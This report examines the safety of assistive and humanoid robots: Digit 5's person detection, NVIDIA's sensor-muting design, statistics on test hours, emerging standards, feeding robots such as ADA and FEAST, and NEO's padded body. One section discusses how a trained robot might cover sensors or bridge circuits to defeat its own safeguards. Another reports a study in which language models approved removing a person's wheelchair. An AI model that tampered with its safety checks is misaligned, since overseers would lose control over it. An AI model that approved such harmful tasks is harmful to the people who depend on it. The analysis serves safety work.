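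Sitting down under power is much safer than collapsing, but its main drawback is the time it takes. Suppose the robot takes 0.3 seconds to detect someone and 2 seconds to sit down. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.7 metres in that time. The robot would have to detect them about 5.5 metres away to finish sitting before they came within reach of a fall. Someone who came round a corner 2 metres away would reach the robot in 1.25 seconds, before it had finished sitting.

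The robot also has to stay on its feet when the floor is uneven or someone bumps into it. Le Fil Robotique's *Le Digit 5 d'Agility gagne de nouvelles jambes, batteries et améliorations* (2026) mentions a test in which Agility abruptly removed the floor beneath the robot, which took a corrective step and kept hold of its load. The demonstration is impressive, but a safety case would need data on how often the robot falls in such tests, with different loads and on wet or cluttered floors.

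None of these responses would suit a walking robot that was helping someone out of a chair. Sitting down could pull the person down too, and stepping away would remove their support. Standing still might be the least bad choice, but then both of them would depend on the robot's balance controller. The robot would need another safe response, such as first lowering the person back into the chair.

### Announced, inspected and certified

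At a trade show in May 2025, Agility's chief product officer, Melonee Wise, said there were "zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots" (Tech Briefs, 2025). She meant robots that can share a space with a person without the two touching the same things, as distinct from collaborative safety, in which both can handle the same object at once. Agility's goal therefore excludes the kind of contact an assistive robot needs.

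The company's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, sounds more confident in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, where she calls cooperative safety a hard problem and adds that "we have solved it". She was describing the design of a robot that had not yet been introduced, and outside certifiers have to judge whether her claim holds for the finished machine.

The certification work was under way in June 2026, when NVIDIA, which supplies the computer for Digit's person detection, launched its Halos for Robotics safety system. NVIDIA runs an accredited inspection laboratory that checks whether robot makers have integrated its safety components correctly. Agility is using the laboratory to inspect Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity "before final third-party certification", and would then take the inspection report to an independent body such as TÜV Rheinland. The body's independence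 matters because NVIDIA has a commercial interest in robots that use its computers.

Neither Pearl nor Claims Journal reports that certification of Digit 5's person detection is complete. Pearl mentions a November 2025 safety test that Agility called "OSHA-recognized", but that test involved an earlier Digit. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, recognises testing laboratories and does not approve individual robots.

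Digit 5's first customer deliveries have also slipped from the December 2026 date in an earlier plan. By the September launch, according to Le Fil Robotique, Agility expected early access in the first half of 2027 and general availability late that year. The CE marking that would allow sales in the European Union was still a target. As of December 2026, Agility has designed Digit 5 to work near people and shown that it can, but the robot has yet to build up a record of doing so at customers' sites.

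### Why put a neural network in the safety function?

The laser scanners that guard factory arms can't distinguish people from objects. That matters little in a clear space, but Digit has to walk up to shelves and pick things up. Wise pointed out that wheeled robots stay safe mainly by avoiding contact, which is difficult for a machine whose purpose is to touch things. With only a scanner, Digit would either stop at every shelf or need so many exceptions that a person beside the shelf might go undetected.

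A neural network can be trained to distinguish a person from a pillar. Other robots already use networks this way, but mostly outside the safety function. If the planner in Gemini Robotics makes a mistake, for example, any separate safeguards are still in place. In Digit 5, detecting people is a safety function, so if the robot misses a person, the protection has failed.

NVIDIA designed the system to limit how much depends on the network. The main computer, IGX Thor, runs the demanding image processing. The same chip also contains a "safety island", a small, physically isolated processor with its own power, clock and connections. If the main processor crashes or overheats, the island can still react. NVIDIA says the island is capable of SIL 3, a level on another reliability scale. SIL 3 corresponds to a chance of dangerous failure between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million per hour, the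 same range as performance level e.

NVIDIA explains how such a system handles information in its design for fixed cameras mounted around a building:

1. A neural network finds and follows people and vehicles in the camera images, and turns what it finds into simple events, such as "person entered loading area".
2. A monitor checks whether the images are good enough to trust. It looks for blocked cameras, lost connections and out-of-distribution input, which means images unlike those in the training data.
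3. An integrator combines events from several cameras, passes on those that reach a high level of confidence and discards any that arrive too late.
4. A decision program on the safety island follows a short list of fixed rules. It can stop the robot, change its speed or return control to simpler safeguards.

The monitor addresses a common weakness of neural networks, which may produce a confident output for an image even when there is no basis for it. If the lights in a warehouse dim, for example, the monitor raises an alert and the decision program switches to the robot's onboard sensors until conditions recover.

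This arrangement protects well against crashes, blocked cameras and dim light, but much less well when the picture is clear and the network fails to detect someone, such as a worker crouching behind a pallet. The image may look ordinary, so the monitor raises no alert. The safety island then receives no event and correctly follows its rules for an empty area. The island's low failure rate covers only faults in its own circuits, so it does not account for people the network misses.

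A high confidence threshold prevents nuisance stops from shadows, but it makes the system more likely to ignore a half-hidden person. Discarding late events keeps the robot from acting on old information, but the robot should still respond cautiously to a late warning about a person.

Digit may need a different fallback from the one in this design, because a walking robot whose cameras fail has to find a clear place to sit without being able to check what is beneath it. A forklift with an unreliable camera can use its laser scanners and, if necessary, stand still on its four wheels.

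### A forklift with its sensors muted

NVIDIA's worked example is a driverless forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, the forklift's own sensors can wrongly register the walls and cargo as obstacles, which makes the forklift move very slowly or stop. Cameras in the building watch the loading area and the trailer's entrance. While the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras detect nobody in the loading area, the decision program mutes the forklift's onboard safety system so that it can work at full speed. When a worker steps into the loading area, or the cameras' view gets worse, the program turns the safety system back on.

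Muting is an old technique. A light curtain on a conveyor may be suspended for the few seconds a pallet takes to pass, provided that separate sensors confirm it is a pallet. Here a neural network supplies the evidence that muting is safe, which is new.

This changes the consequences of an error. Suppose the cameras miss one entry in 1,000 and the forklift's onboard sensors miss one person in 100,000. If the onboard sensors are always on, adding the cameras can only improve safety. While the sensors are muted, the worker depends on the cameras alone, which are 100 times more likely to miss someone. If the network fails to report a person, the effect is the same as if it had reported that the area was clear.

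The system also has limited time to respond. A worker walking at 1.6 metres per second would cross a loading area 4 metres deep in 2.5 seconds. Within that time, the cameras have to detect the worker, the onboard system has to restart, and the forklift has to slow down. Someone already hidden inside the trailer when the muting began would not have those 2.5 seconds.

TÜV Rheinland inspected the example as a safety concept. The inspection is useful evidence that the logic is sound, but it can't establish how often the cameras would miss someone at a particular warehouse. Safety and productivity still conflict when deciding how much certainty to require from the camera detections before the sensors are switched off, although NVIDIA concludes that the two "are no longer in tension".

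Designers of an assistive robot would face many similar temptations. For example, they could let an AI system mute the robot's contact sensor whenever camera images suggested that it was washing someone normally. If the AI mistook a struggle for normal washing, the sensor would be muted when the person needed it. It would be safer to keep the sensor on and raise its force limit to a fixed value for washing.

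### Three million hours without a failure

How could Agility show that a network is reliable enough? The earlier figure of three million test hours comes from a short calculation. If failures happen at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is:

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below λ, testers need T to be so long that a system failing at that rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of getting through without a failure:

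e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = 2.996 / λ

If λ is one in a million per hour, which is the upper limit for performance level d, T is about three million hours. A failure during the test increases the required test time.

| Dangerous failures during the test | Hours needed for the same claim |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |

Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation across nine customer sites, according to Claims Journal. Even if no dangerous failures had occurred in that time, the record would show only that the failure rate is below about one in 22,000 hours, which corresponds to performance level a. The record provides almost no evidence about person detection, because the earlier robots worked behind barriers that kept people away.

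A large fleet could collect the hours fairly quickly. Ticong (2026), in *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*, reports that Agility wants the robot to work more than 20 hours a day. At 20 hours a day, 500 robots would reach three million hours in 300 days, but the workers this evidence is meant to protect would be working around the robots while it was collected.

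Hours are also a poor unit for this safety function, because an hour the robot spends alone in an aisle doesn't test it. At the ten approaches an hour assumed earlier for Gemini's planner, testers would need 30 million approaches without a miss. A thousand simulators running in parallel, at ten seconds per approach, could finish these in about three and a half days. The result would apply only to simulated people in simulated light, so testers would still have to show that real people in real light are no harder to detect.

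Combining detectors that fail for different reasons is more practical. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype for factory arms in which a neural network distinguishes people from automated vehicles. The prototype also uses conventional motion detection, without AI, to help detect people whose appearance the network doesn't recognise, such as someone in unusual protective clothing.

Suppose the network misses one approach in 10,000 and the motion detector misses one in 1,000. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same approach once in 10 million. Testers could support the first figure with about 30,000 approaches and the second with about 3,000, if neither system missed any. At one approach a minute, that would take about 70 eight-hour days with real people, which is feasible for a company.

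As with Gemini's layers of safeguards, the saving shrinks if the same conditions, such as thick steam, make both detectors fail, and 33,000 approaches are too few to rule that out. The motion detector would also be harder to use on Digit than in a factory cell, because the whole image moves when the robot walks.

### Standards that are still being written

Existing industrial robot standards do not settle how a walking robot should stop or how to assess a network that detects people. Two documents in preparation address these gaps.

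ISO 25785-1 will set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, meaning robots that must keep balancing. The description covers legged robots and some that balance on wheels, and avoids the vague word "humanoid". The problems Wise lists as needing solutions before such robots can leave their enclosures suggest what the standard needs to cover. They include how a robot should respond to faults, control a load and detect people. In July 2025 Automation World reported that the proposal had been accepted for review, with completion expected within four years. Agility Robotics later wrote that experts were still "actively building" the standard, so Digit 5 will probably reach customers before the standard for its kind of robot is finished.

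Agility helps lead that work alongside Boston Dynamics and an industry association. Manufacturers often write standards for new machines because few other people have the experience, but they also have an interest in requirements their own products can meet.

The other document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, covers AI in any kind of safety function. It builds on a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which states that some AI can't satisfy ordinary functional safety methods and needs extra measures to compensate. NVIDIA called the new specification "upcoming" in June 2026.

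Agility, which contributes to TS 22440, wants it to reflect two principles. The first is that developers should measure how well a model performs, find out where and why it fails, and manage the remaining risk. The second is that they should keep monitoring the model in use, since conditions may change unexpectedly. This approach relies on several smaller kinds of evidence instead of one enormous test, which is sensible given how large that test would have to be. An assessor must still judge how much assurance a monitor, a fallback and a study of known failures provide together, and there is no simple way to convert them into a rate of failures per hour.

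Monitoring is more informative if the robot has a second way of detecting people. Whenever the second sensor detects someone the network missed, engineers get an example of a failure that hurt nobody. With the network alone, they might learn about a miss only after someone is injured.

European law will apply sooner than either document. The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It covers safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Manufacturers must involve an independent notified body in assessing these components, or a self-evolving safety system built into a complete machine, instead of relying on their own assessment to declare compliance. The regulation also requires that such machines keep to their defined task and movement space, that people can correct them at any time, and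 that their safety systems record data about safety-related decisions.

A manufacturer might argue that a network whose values never change after delivery is not "self-evolving", even though machine learning produced it. But manufacturers will want to update these networks, and a fixed network is no easier to inspect than a changing one. It would be safer to read the term as covering both. Agility plans to expand in Europe from early 2027, so Digit 5 may be one of the first robots affected.

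### A robot that can reach its own safeguards

All these safeguards depend on the robot not tampering with them. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson question this assumption in a 2026 essay announcing Convergent Robotics, a research group that plans to look for dangerous behaviour in AI-controlled robots. They argue that a sufficiently dexterous robot could remove its guardrails by changing its own body, which would make safety hardware on the robot much harder to secure. Robots could also maintain or build other robots.

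The essay offers this as a possibility and reports no case of it. A robot trained by trial and error earns less reward when a safety stop interrupts its work. If hanging a cloth over a sensor prevented the interruptions, training could reinforce that behaviour as it does any other useful movement, without any malice on the robot's part. People remove saw guards for similar reasons.

A separate safety controller addresses part of the objection. The planning program can't rewrite the controller's code or cancel its stop if engineers haven't given it a connection that allows this. Simple physical tampering would usually fail too, because a well-designed circuit treats an unplugged sensor as a fault and stops the machine. A monitor like NVIDIA's would detect a covered camera.

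More skilful tampering is harder to prevent. Someone who understands a circuit can bridge two contacts so that a missing sensor appears to be working, and a robot with the same knowledge and good enough hands could in principle do the same. The tool on the robot's arm matters a lot. Digit can carry a simple paddle, which could hardly open a panel, or a five-fingered hand, which might be able to. Designers can put safety circuits out of reach of the robot's own arms, although another robot could still get to them.

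Safeguards away from the robot's body avoid some of this danger. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that FORT Robotics is supplying a handheld stop device for Digit 5 and sensing that extends beyond the robot's own. Both depend on a working connection, as the external controller did when the early Digit fell, so the robot still needs an onboard controller, within its own reach, that can bring it down gently when the link is lost.

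Alt and colleagues also point out that shutting down robots already in use may mean physically visiting many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection would make shutdowns faster, but it would give attackers a way in and raise privacy concerns. In a warehouse, staff can do the robots' work by hand while engineers fix a fault, but someone who relies on a robot to get out of bed would need other help the same morning.

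## Feeding robots, where touching the person is the task

A feeding robot has to bring a fork to someone's lips, so contact with the person usually means that the robot is doing its job. A flesh-sensing stop like SawStop's would end the meal at the first bite, and a proximity sensor would halt the fork a few centimetres short of the mouth.

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, describes a University of Washington trial in which a man leaned forward for his food while the robot was still approaching. The robot's obstacle map registered a collision just short of the target, and the robot reported a failure. The man pressed "retry" on his phone, and the arm moved the rest of the way to his face. The engineers later widened the accepted error in the fork's final position from 0.5 to 2.5 centimetres.

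A feeding robot needs safeguards that allow gentle contact at the mouth but react when the fork presses too hard or moves toward an eye. They have to work for people who may be unable to push the robot's arm away.

### A spoon on a fixed path and a fork that follows the mouth

Obi, one of the few commercial feeding robots still on sale, is a small table-mounted arm that costs about $8,600. It cannot detect food or faces, so it moves its spoon along preset paths and the user leans forward to eat. It can detect a collision after it happens but does not plan around obstacles.

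This simplicity makes Obi easier to predict. No vision error can steer the spoon towards an eye, but the spoon still goes to its usual place if the user has slumped sideways. Users must be able to lean forward to eat from it. Nanavati and colleagues suggest that fixed motions, which can drop food and strain the user's neck, may be why most earlier commercial feeders disappeared.

The feeding robot ADA costs about $50,000 and uses a camera on its arm's wrist. The user taps a piece of food on a phone or tablet. The robot skewers it with a fork, finds the user's face and moves the fork in a straight line to just outside the mouth.

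*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025), from Cornell University, describes a feeding robot that also holds a drink with a straw and wipes the user's mouth. For someone who cannot lean forward, the robot continuously tracks their head and places the food inside their mouth.

### What protects the face

The first protection is a light arm. According to the University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025), Jonathan Ko, who is paralysed and helped design and test ADA, wanted a light robot because a heavy one might tilt a table. A lighter arm also hits less hard. Under the formula for factory arms, an arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms may approach a face at 0.13 metres per second, and one with an effective mass of 2 kilograms at 0.20. ADA moves to the mouth at up to 0.12 metres per second.

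That formula is for blunt contact, and a fork is sharp. ADA therefore has a force sensor in the fork's handle and stops a movement when the force passes a threshold. The threshold is 1 newton when the fork approaches the face, about 50 newtons when it stabs food, and 4 newtons otherwise.

A rough calculation shows why the threshold near the face has to be so low. Suppose a metal fork has four tines, each with a tip area of 0.5 square millimetres. At the face's pressure limit of 110 newtons per square centimetre, the four tips together could press with at most 2.2 newtons. If only one tine touched the skin, the limit would be 0.55 newtons, so even a 1-newton threshold could be too high.

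The arm starts to stop when the force reaches the threshold, but the force can keep rising after that. At 0.12 metres per second, a 50-millisecond delay lets the fork travel another 6 millimetres, which is enough to injure an eye, although a cheek can absorb it.

Changing the threshold during the meal also creates a risk like the one in the Therac-25, which could combine the beam current for one mode with the turntable position for another. If ADA's program kept the food threshold while the fork moved to the face, the fork could press 50 times harder than intended. A separate check that the threshold matches the arm's position would guard against this.

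A watchdog, a small program that monitors the other safeguards, checks 60 times a second that the force sensor and stop button are connected and that nobody has pressed the button. If half a second passes without an "all clear" from the watchdog, the arm stops. This protects the user even if the watchdog crashes, but the fork could move 6 centimetres in that half second.

The stop button is a standard accessibility switch, placed where the user can reach it. It plugs into the audio socket of the laptop that also plans the arm's movements, so it relies on software even though it looks like a physical interlock. If the laptop froze, the button, watchdog and force threshold would probably fail together, and safety would depend on how the arm responded to losing its commands.

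Jenamani and colleagues use a watchdog and stop buttons too, and add several other protections:

- **Limits on where a face can be:** if the camera finds a face outside the expected zone, such as a caregiver standing behind the user, the robot goes to a safe state.
- **Collision monitoring:** the robot compares the torque in its joints with the torque it expects, and reacts to a mismatch.
- **Compliant control:** while the fork is inside the mouth, the arm yields when the user pushes against it.
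- **A breakaway fork:** the fork's holder has a deliberate weak point that snaps under excessive force, which leaves only the fork tip in the mouth.

The breakaway fork is the most independent of these safety measures because it needs no sensor, program or power. But when it detaches, it leaves a loose object in the mouth of someone who may be unable to remove it, so another person still has to be nearby.

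### Backing away from the mouth

Stopping and staying still is a poor response when a feeding robot's fork is between someone's teeth. ABB's *Collision Detection* describes an option on some factory arms that makes the robot stop after a collision and then back up to release the pressure.

A trial of ADA showed why the robot must be able to back away after contact. The fork missed a piece of food, hit the plate and stayed pressed against it. The force was above the threshold, so the program rejected every new movement, including the one that would have lifted the fork. A researcher had to raise the arm by hand. The team then added a recovery movement that lifts the arm by 1 centimetre. A fork pressed against someone's gum would need a similar exception.

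A feeding robot should normally withdraw along the path it came in on, since that path was clear a moment earlier and a sideways movement could lever the fork against the teeth. If the user has bitten down, pulling hard could hurt them, so the arm should go slack and wait. If the force sensor fails, ADA stops, which avoids moving without force readings but could leave the fork in the user's mouth. Withdrawing slowly would often be safer there, though not while the user is biting the fork.

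### What went wrong at the table

Disabled people had also used earlier feeding robots. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes tests of one with eight people in a laboratory and with Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia, at his home. ADA's first study took place in a cafeteria, offices and conference rooms, where five participants and Ko each ate a meal of their choice. The Cornell team's robot fed two people who had helped develop it, Aimee Whitneck and Benjamin Howe, in their homes.

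| | ADA, on campus | FEAST, at home |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 2 |
| Meals | 6 | 6, one of them a protein shake |
| Successful attempts to pick up food | 137 of 182 | 106 of 122 |
| Successful deliveries to the mouth | 94% for one person, 100% for the others | 70 of 76 |
| Times a researcher had to intervene | 24 | 18 |

Neither paper reports an injury. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the robots delivered only about 207 bites across the two studies. With no injuries in that many bites, the true rate could still be as high as 1.4 per cent per bite, or about one injury every four meals of the length eaten in these studies. Researchers also stood by throughout, ready to cut the power.

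Most of the failures were mundane, such as strawberries sliding off the fork or a web page that would not load. The log of ADA's campus meals also records how the safeguards themselves performed:

- During one meal the arm made an unexpectedly large swing. A researcher pressed the stop button, but the press did not register, so a colleague shut down the control program. The team later replaced a worn adapter.
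- At the next meal the arm made another large swing. Ko pressed the button and the arm stopped at once.
- A third user pressed the button by mistake, and researchers had to restart the program before she could go on eating.
- The force sensor lost its wireless connection or stopped sending data eight times, in two of the six meals.

Three presses are too few to estimate a failure rate, but one failure among them is a bad sign for the safeguard of last resort. The watchdog was supposed to confirm that the button was connected, but it evidently did not detect the problem with the worn adapter.

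After the two large swings, the engineers made the program reject any plan that turned a joint too far. During the next meal, the only route the program could find away from the plate required a large swing, so the arm was stuck. A researcher raised the limit and restarted it.

Ko then used ADA at home for five days and ate ten meals with it. In six of them, the robot brought at least 80 per cent of bites to his mouth without his help. Poor lighting caused many of the problems. Reflections from his forehead interfered with the face detector, so a caregiver put a cap on him.

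### One interrupted meal in three

If each bite has a probability p of causing a nuisance stop, and stops occur independently, the probability that a meal of n bites includes at least one is:

P(interrupted meal) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a safeguard has a 1 per cent chance of stopping needlessly on each bite, it has a 33 per cent chance of interrupting a 40-bite meal at least once. Someone who eats three meals a day would therefore have about one meal a day interrupted. To interrupt only one meal in 100, the safeguard could stop needlessly on no more than about one bite in 4,000.

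ADA's force sensor did much worse, losing its signal eight times in 137 bites (about 6 per cent). If the losses had been independent, they would have affected about three quarters of the six meals, but they clustered in two. One user had five of the losses, and researchers had to restart the sensor or its software for four of them.

Raising the force threshold reduces nuisance stops but makes the robot more likely to miss a harmful contact. The table illustrates this with assumed forces that follow a bell curve. Harmless contact averages 0.6 newtons, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and harmful contact averages 2 newtons, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

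| Threshold | Nuisance stops per bite | Meals of 40 bites interrupted | Harmful contacts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 N | 2.3% | 60% | 2.3% |
| 1.1 N | 0.6% | 22% | 3.6% |
| 1.2 N | 0.1% | 5% | 5.5% |
| 1.4 N | 0.003% | 0.1% | 11.5% |

Suppose a harmful contact happens once in 10,000 bites. For someone who eats three such meals a day, raising the threshold from 1.0 to 1.2 newtons would avoid about 940 needless stops a year but miss one more harmful contact about every seven years. Most people would probably accept that exchange if a missed contact meant a sore lip, but few would if it meant a damaged eye.

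The best threshold therefore depends on how much harm a missed contact can do, which designers can reduce. A silicone fork does less harm, so it allows a higher threshold. Designers can also help by making stops easier to recover from. Users can undo a pause in ADA's app with one tap, whereas a researcher had to restart the program after the stop button was pressed.

Easy recovery can also be dangerous. The man who leaned forward pressed "retry" after three harmless failures near his face, and each time the arm finished its approach. Someone used to this may, like the Therac-25's operators, press it just as quickly when the machine has stopped for a good reason.

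### When the user cannot press, pull away or speak

A stop button only protects people who can press it in time. That is harder during a meal for the many disabled people who control their devices with their mouths. One of ADA's users relied on voice control, which he could not use while chewing. Ko uses a mouth joystick that he clicks by sucking air through a straw, and doing that with food in his mouth could make him choke. After a bite, he had to move his head around the fork to reach the joystick and send the robot away.

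One user's phone browser repeatedly opened full-screen pop-ups over the controls. Twice this happened while the arm was moving, and the app cancelled the movement because it was no longer on screen. This was sensible, since the user could not have reached the pause control.

A robot that needs a continuing sign of consent would be safer than one that relies on the user to object. For example, it could advance only while the user's mouth stayed open, and withdraw if the mouth closed or the camera lost sight of it. FEAST waits for an open mouth before it approaches, but people also open their mouths to talk. Howe therefore created his own signal for meals with company, which was to hold his mouth open continuously.

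People with cognitive disabilities may find it difficult to give any deliberate signal. According to *Human-Robot Commensality* (2022), the feeders then on the market all required the user to trigger each bite, which was one reason they had not become popular. *WAFFLE* (2025) describes a system in which wearable sensors pick up chewing, speech and head movements, and a trained model uses this data to predict when the user is ready for a bite. The user sets the confidence level the prediction must reach before the robot proceeds.

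WAFFLE trained its model on 14 people without motor impairments, whom Obi fed from the front. Someone with a tremor or a weak swallow may chew and move quite differently. A wrong prediction is also more serious for a person who cannot turn away. For such a user, a caregiver within reach is still the most dependable safeguard, though it reduces the independence the robot was meant to provide.

### How much risk users want to take

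When Nanavati and colleagues asked their five participants what feeding robots most needed to improve, four put speed first and one put portability first. A typical bite with the robot took between 1 and almost 2.5 minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Four of the five participants, and Ko, said they had been confident of staying safe.

Safety came up more strongly when Jenamani and colleagues interviewed 21 people who need help with eating. One called safety "the most important part" and worried that the robot might try to feed him while his head was turned. Another wanted the arm to move as fast as possible until it got close to his face. A third, who has a breathing tube in his neck, has to eat slowly, so a fast robot would be dangerous for him even if it never touched him too hard.

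Independence matters at least as much to many users. Tyler Schrenk, who worked on ADA's design until his death in 2023, for a long time let only his mother feed him. With a robot, he said, "it would be me feeding me, and that would be huge." Ko found it "weirdly empowering" to choose his own bites even though the meal took about three times as long. Robot feeding should therefore be compared with being fed by another person, which has its own frustrations, rather than with a perfectly safe meal.

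Ko also managed one of the risks himself. When the light was too poor for reliable face detection, he did not want the robot "nearing my eyes", so he steered the arm by remote control instead. He later found a starting position from which a single, predictable joint movement brought the fork to his mouth.

FEAST lets users change the robot's behaviour by asking in ordinary language. A language model turns the request into new settings, and a separate program checks them against fixed limits. The only steps the model can add to a routine are a pause, a wait for a gesture, and a retreat from positions the team has tested. If the model misunderstands a request, the result may be annoying but should stay within those limits.

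At her first meal, Whitneck asked the robot to bring everything as close to her mouth as possible, and the model set the distance to the permitted minimum of 7 centimetres. That was still too far for her, so a researcher lowered the limit to 6. According to the paper, the team allowed only the soft silicone fork for feeding outside the mouth, yet Whitneck, who leans forward to eat, used a metal one at every meal.

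Both changes may have been reasonable, but they show that a limit protects the user only if the people who can change it leave it in place. A good division of control would let users choose speed, distance and timing within a tested range, and require an engineer's assessment before anyone changes the range or the fork. Users should have a say in that assessment, because a limit that makes eating impossible also harms them.

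### Sleeves and slings

Dressing and lifting need safe states of their own, because the robot is holding the person or something wrapped around them.

| Task | If the robot freezes | If it lets go | Safer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | The fork stays in the mouth | The fork may fall or stay in the mouth | Withdraw slowly in a straight line |
| Dressing | The sleeve holds the person's arm | The person is free but half dressed | Slacken the cloth, then open the gripper |
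| Lifting | The person hangs in the air | The person falls | Lower the person onto the nearest support |

Backing away is the right response when a robot is feeding someone with a fork, but a dressing robot that backs away while the person's arm is halfway into a sleeve could twist their shoulder. Force is also harder to interpret in dressing, because a snagged elbow and a tight cuff may pull on the gripper equally hard.

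Lifting is the hardest of the three because the safe response is a long movement. Lowering someone 60 centimetres at 5 centimetres per second takes 12 seconds, and the robot has to stay in control throughout, even after the fault that triggered the stop. It needs backup power or a mechanical way to lower the person. If the bed or chair has moved away, lowering may not be safe either.

### Which rules apply

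ISO 13482 is the main safety standard for robots that help people outside factories. The current edition, from 2014, covers "personal care robots", according to ISO. FEAST fits the standard's category of physical assistant robots. Jenamani and colleagues checked their robot against the standard clause by clause and judged that it complied. They addressed many clauses by citing the arm maker's user guide and gave no performance level for the force limit or the stop button, so their self-assessment cannot replace an independent one.

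ISO's revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, extends the standard to commercial service robots and adds material on functional safety. National standards bodies voted on a draft in late 2024, and ISO registered the final draft in July 2025. The revision was still unpublished in June 2026.

The contents list of ISO's 2024 draft suggests that the draft suits feeding robots better than factory standards do. It has separate headings for intended physical contact and collisions, as well as headings for force control, autonomous decisions, power failure and moving a robot in an emergency. As in factories, how reliable a safety function must be depends partly on whether the person could avoid the harm. Someone who cannot turn their head usually can't avoid it, so the required reliability should be higher.

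According to a German summary, the draft ISO standard sets no requirements for transporting people with service robots, so it may not cover a machine that carries someone from bed to bath. It also excludes medical applications.

Whether a robot counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. An arm sold to fetch and carry in any kitchen is probably a service robot, but the same arm may be a medical device if it is sold to feed people who cannot lift a spoon. This is because European and American law both count some products that compensate for a disability as medical devices. *WAFFLE* describes Obi as "FDA-compliant". This does not necessarily mean that the US Food and Drug Administration tested or approved it, since many low-risk devices can be sold there without such a review.

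### A wheelchair moved into the corner

An assistive robot can seriously harm someone without touching them. If it pushes a wheelchair to the far side of the room while the person who uses it is in bed, that person can no longer get up and leave, but the robot's force sensor detects only the normal force of moving a chair.

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Hundt and colleagues tested whether language models would approve tasks like this. They described harmful tasks to four models, running each prompt once, and recorded which tasks each model marked as acceptable for a robot. Taking away a person's mobility aid without permission was the only harmful task that all four models accepted.

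The researchers classify taking away a person's mobility aid as severe harm. It leaves people unable to move around without help, and some regard the aid as part of their body. In the United Kingdom, a sustained pattern of taking someone's aid away can amount to a hate crime.

Each prompt was run only once, so the results cannot show how often a model makes the mistake. If each model approved the task only half the time, all four would still approve it in one test out of 16. The researchers consider one failure enough to call a model unsafe, and they do not treat a clean record as proof of safety. Every model also failed a related test by marking at least one impossible task as feasible.

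The models are now more than two years old, and newer ones may do better. The recent tests described earlier do not show whether they do. RoboHarm used openly hazardous tasks such as stabbing, and ASIMOV-Jailbreak measures resistance to disguised harmful requests. A request to move a wheelchair needs no disguise, because it is often a normal chore. A caregiver may want the chair moved to clean the floor, or its owner may want it by the charger overnight. Whether moving it is harmful depends on what the owner has agreed to and whether they can get the chair back.

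FEAST's language model could not make this mistake, because none of the steps it can add to a routine involves moving furniture. A general household robot needs a longer list of actions, so its designers would have to protect particular objects. They could put electronic tags on the wheelchair, the phone, any speech device and the robot's own stop button. A simple program, separate from the planner, could then block any movement that would take one of these objects more than a metre from the user without the user's confirmation. If the user cannot speak, the program would have to treat silence as a refusal.

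## Home humanoids: limiting how hard the robot can hit

A light arm protects the user of a feeding robot even when every sensor and program fails. 1X, a Norwegian-American company, has applied the same principle to the whole body of NEO, its household humanoid. NEO is 1.68 metres tall but weighs only 30 kilograms, less than a quarter of Digit 5's weight.

1X accepts that its robot will sometimes make wrong decisions and tries to build a body that does little damage when that happens. Making the machine itself less dangerous ranks first in ISO 12100's order of preference. This approach is separate from physical interlocks and software safety policies because it works without detecting a person or following a rule.

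### Tendons, padding and a light arm

In many robot arms, a small, fast motor turns each joint through a gearbox. A gearbox with ratio N multiplies the motor's torque by N, but it also makes the spinning part of the motor, the rotor, much harder to stop from outside:

inertia felt at the joint = N² × inertia of the rotor

A rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² behind a 100:1 gearbox acts like 1 kg·m² at the joint, which adds the equivalent of 4 kilograms to a hand half a metre away. With a 10:1 gearbox, the same rotor adds only 0.04 kilograms.

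Low gearing works only if the motor is strong. The Robot Report reports 1X's claim that NEO's patented Tendon Drive uses the motors with the highest torque for their size in the world. The motors pull on tendons, which lets designers keep much of the weight out of the moving limbs. 1X also lists the joints as 95 per cent backdrivable, so a person can move the arm by pushing on it. Someone pinned by NEO should therefore be able to get free more easily than someone pinned by a factory arm whose brakes are engaged.

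A soft polymer lattice covers the whole Neo robot, and 1X says its joints can't pinch a finger. heise's *1X shows humanoid robot Neo for domestic use* describes an earlier version with an aluminium skeleton, plastic cages around many of its parts and a partly padded fabric suit on top.

The collision model for factory arms shows how much padding can help. The table is based on 2 kilograms of moving arm hitting a face, and on padding with a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre, which is far softer than the face.

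| | Bare arm | Padded arm |
|---|---|---|
| Peak force at 1 m/s | 322 N | 81 N |
| Speed at which the force reaches the 65 N limit | 0.20 m/s | 0.81 m/s |

In the padded collision at 1 metre per second, the covering compresses by 16 millimetres. At 8 metres per second, which 1X gives as the top speed of NEO's hands, it would have to compress by 13 centimetres. A thinner layer would flatten completely, and the hard parts underneath would deliver the rest of the blow.

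1X also states a head injury criterion (HIC) below 250. Crash-test engineers use this measure to judge how violently an impact accelerates the head:

HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration between t₁ and t₂, in g)^2.5

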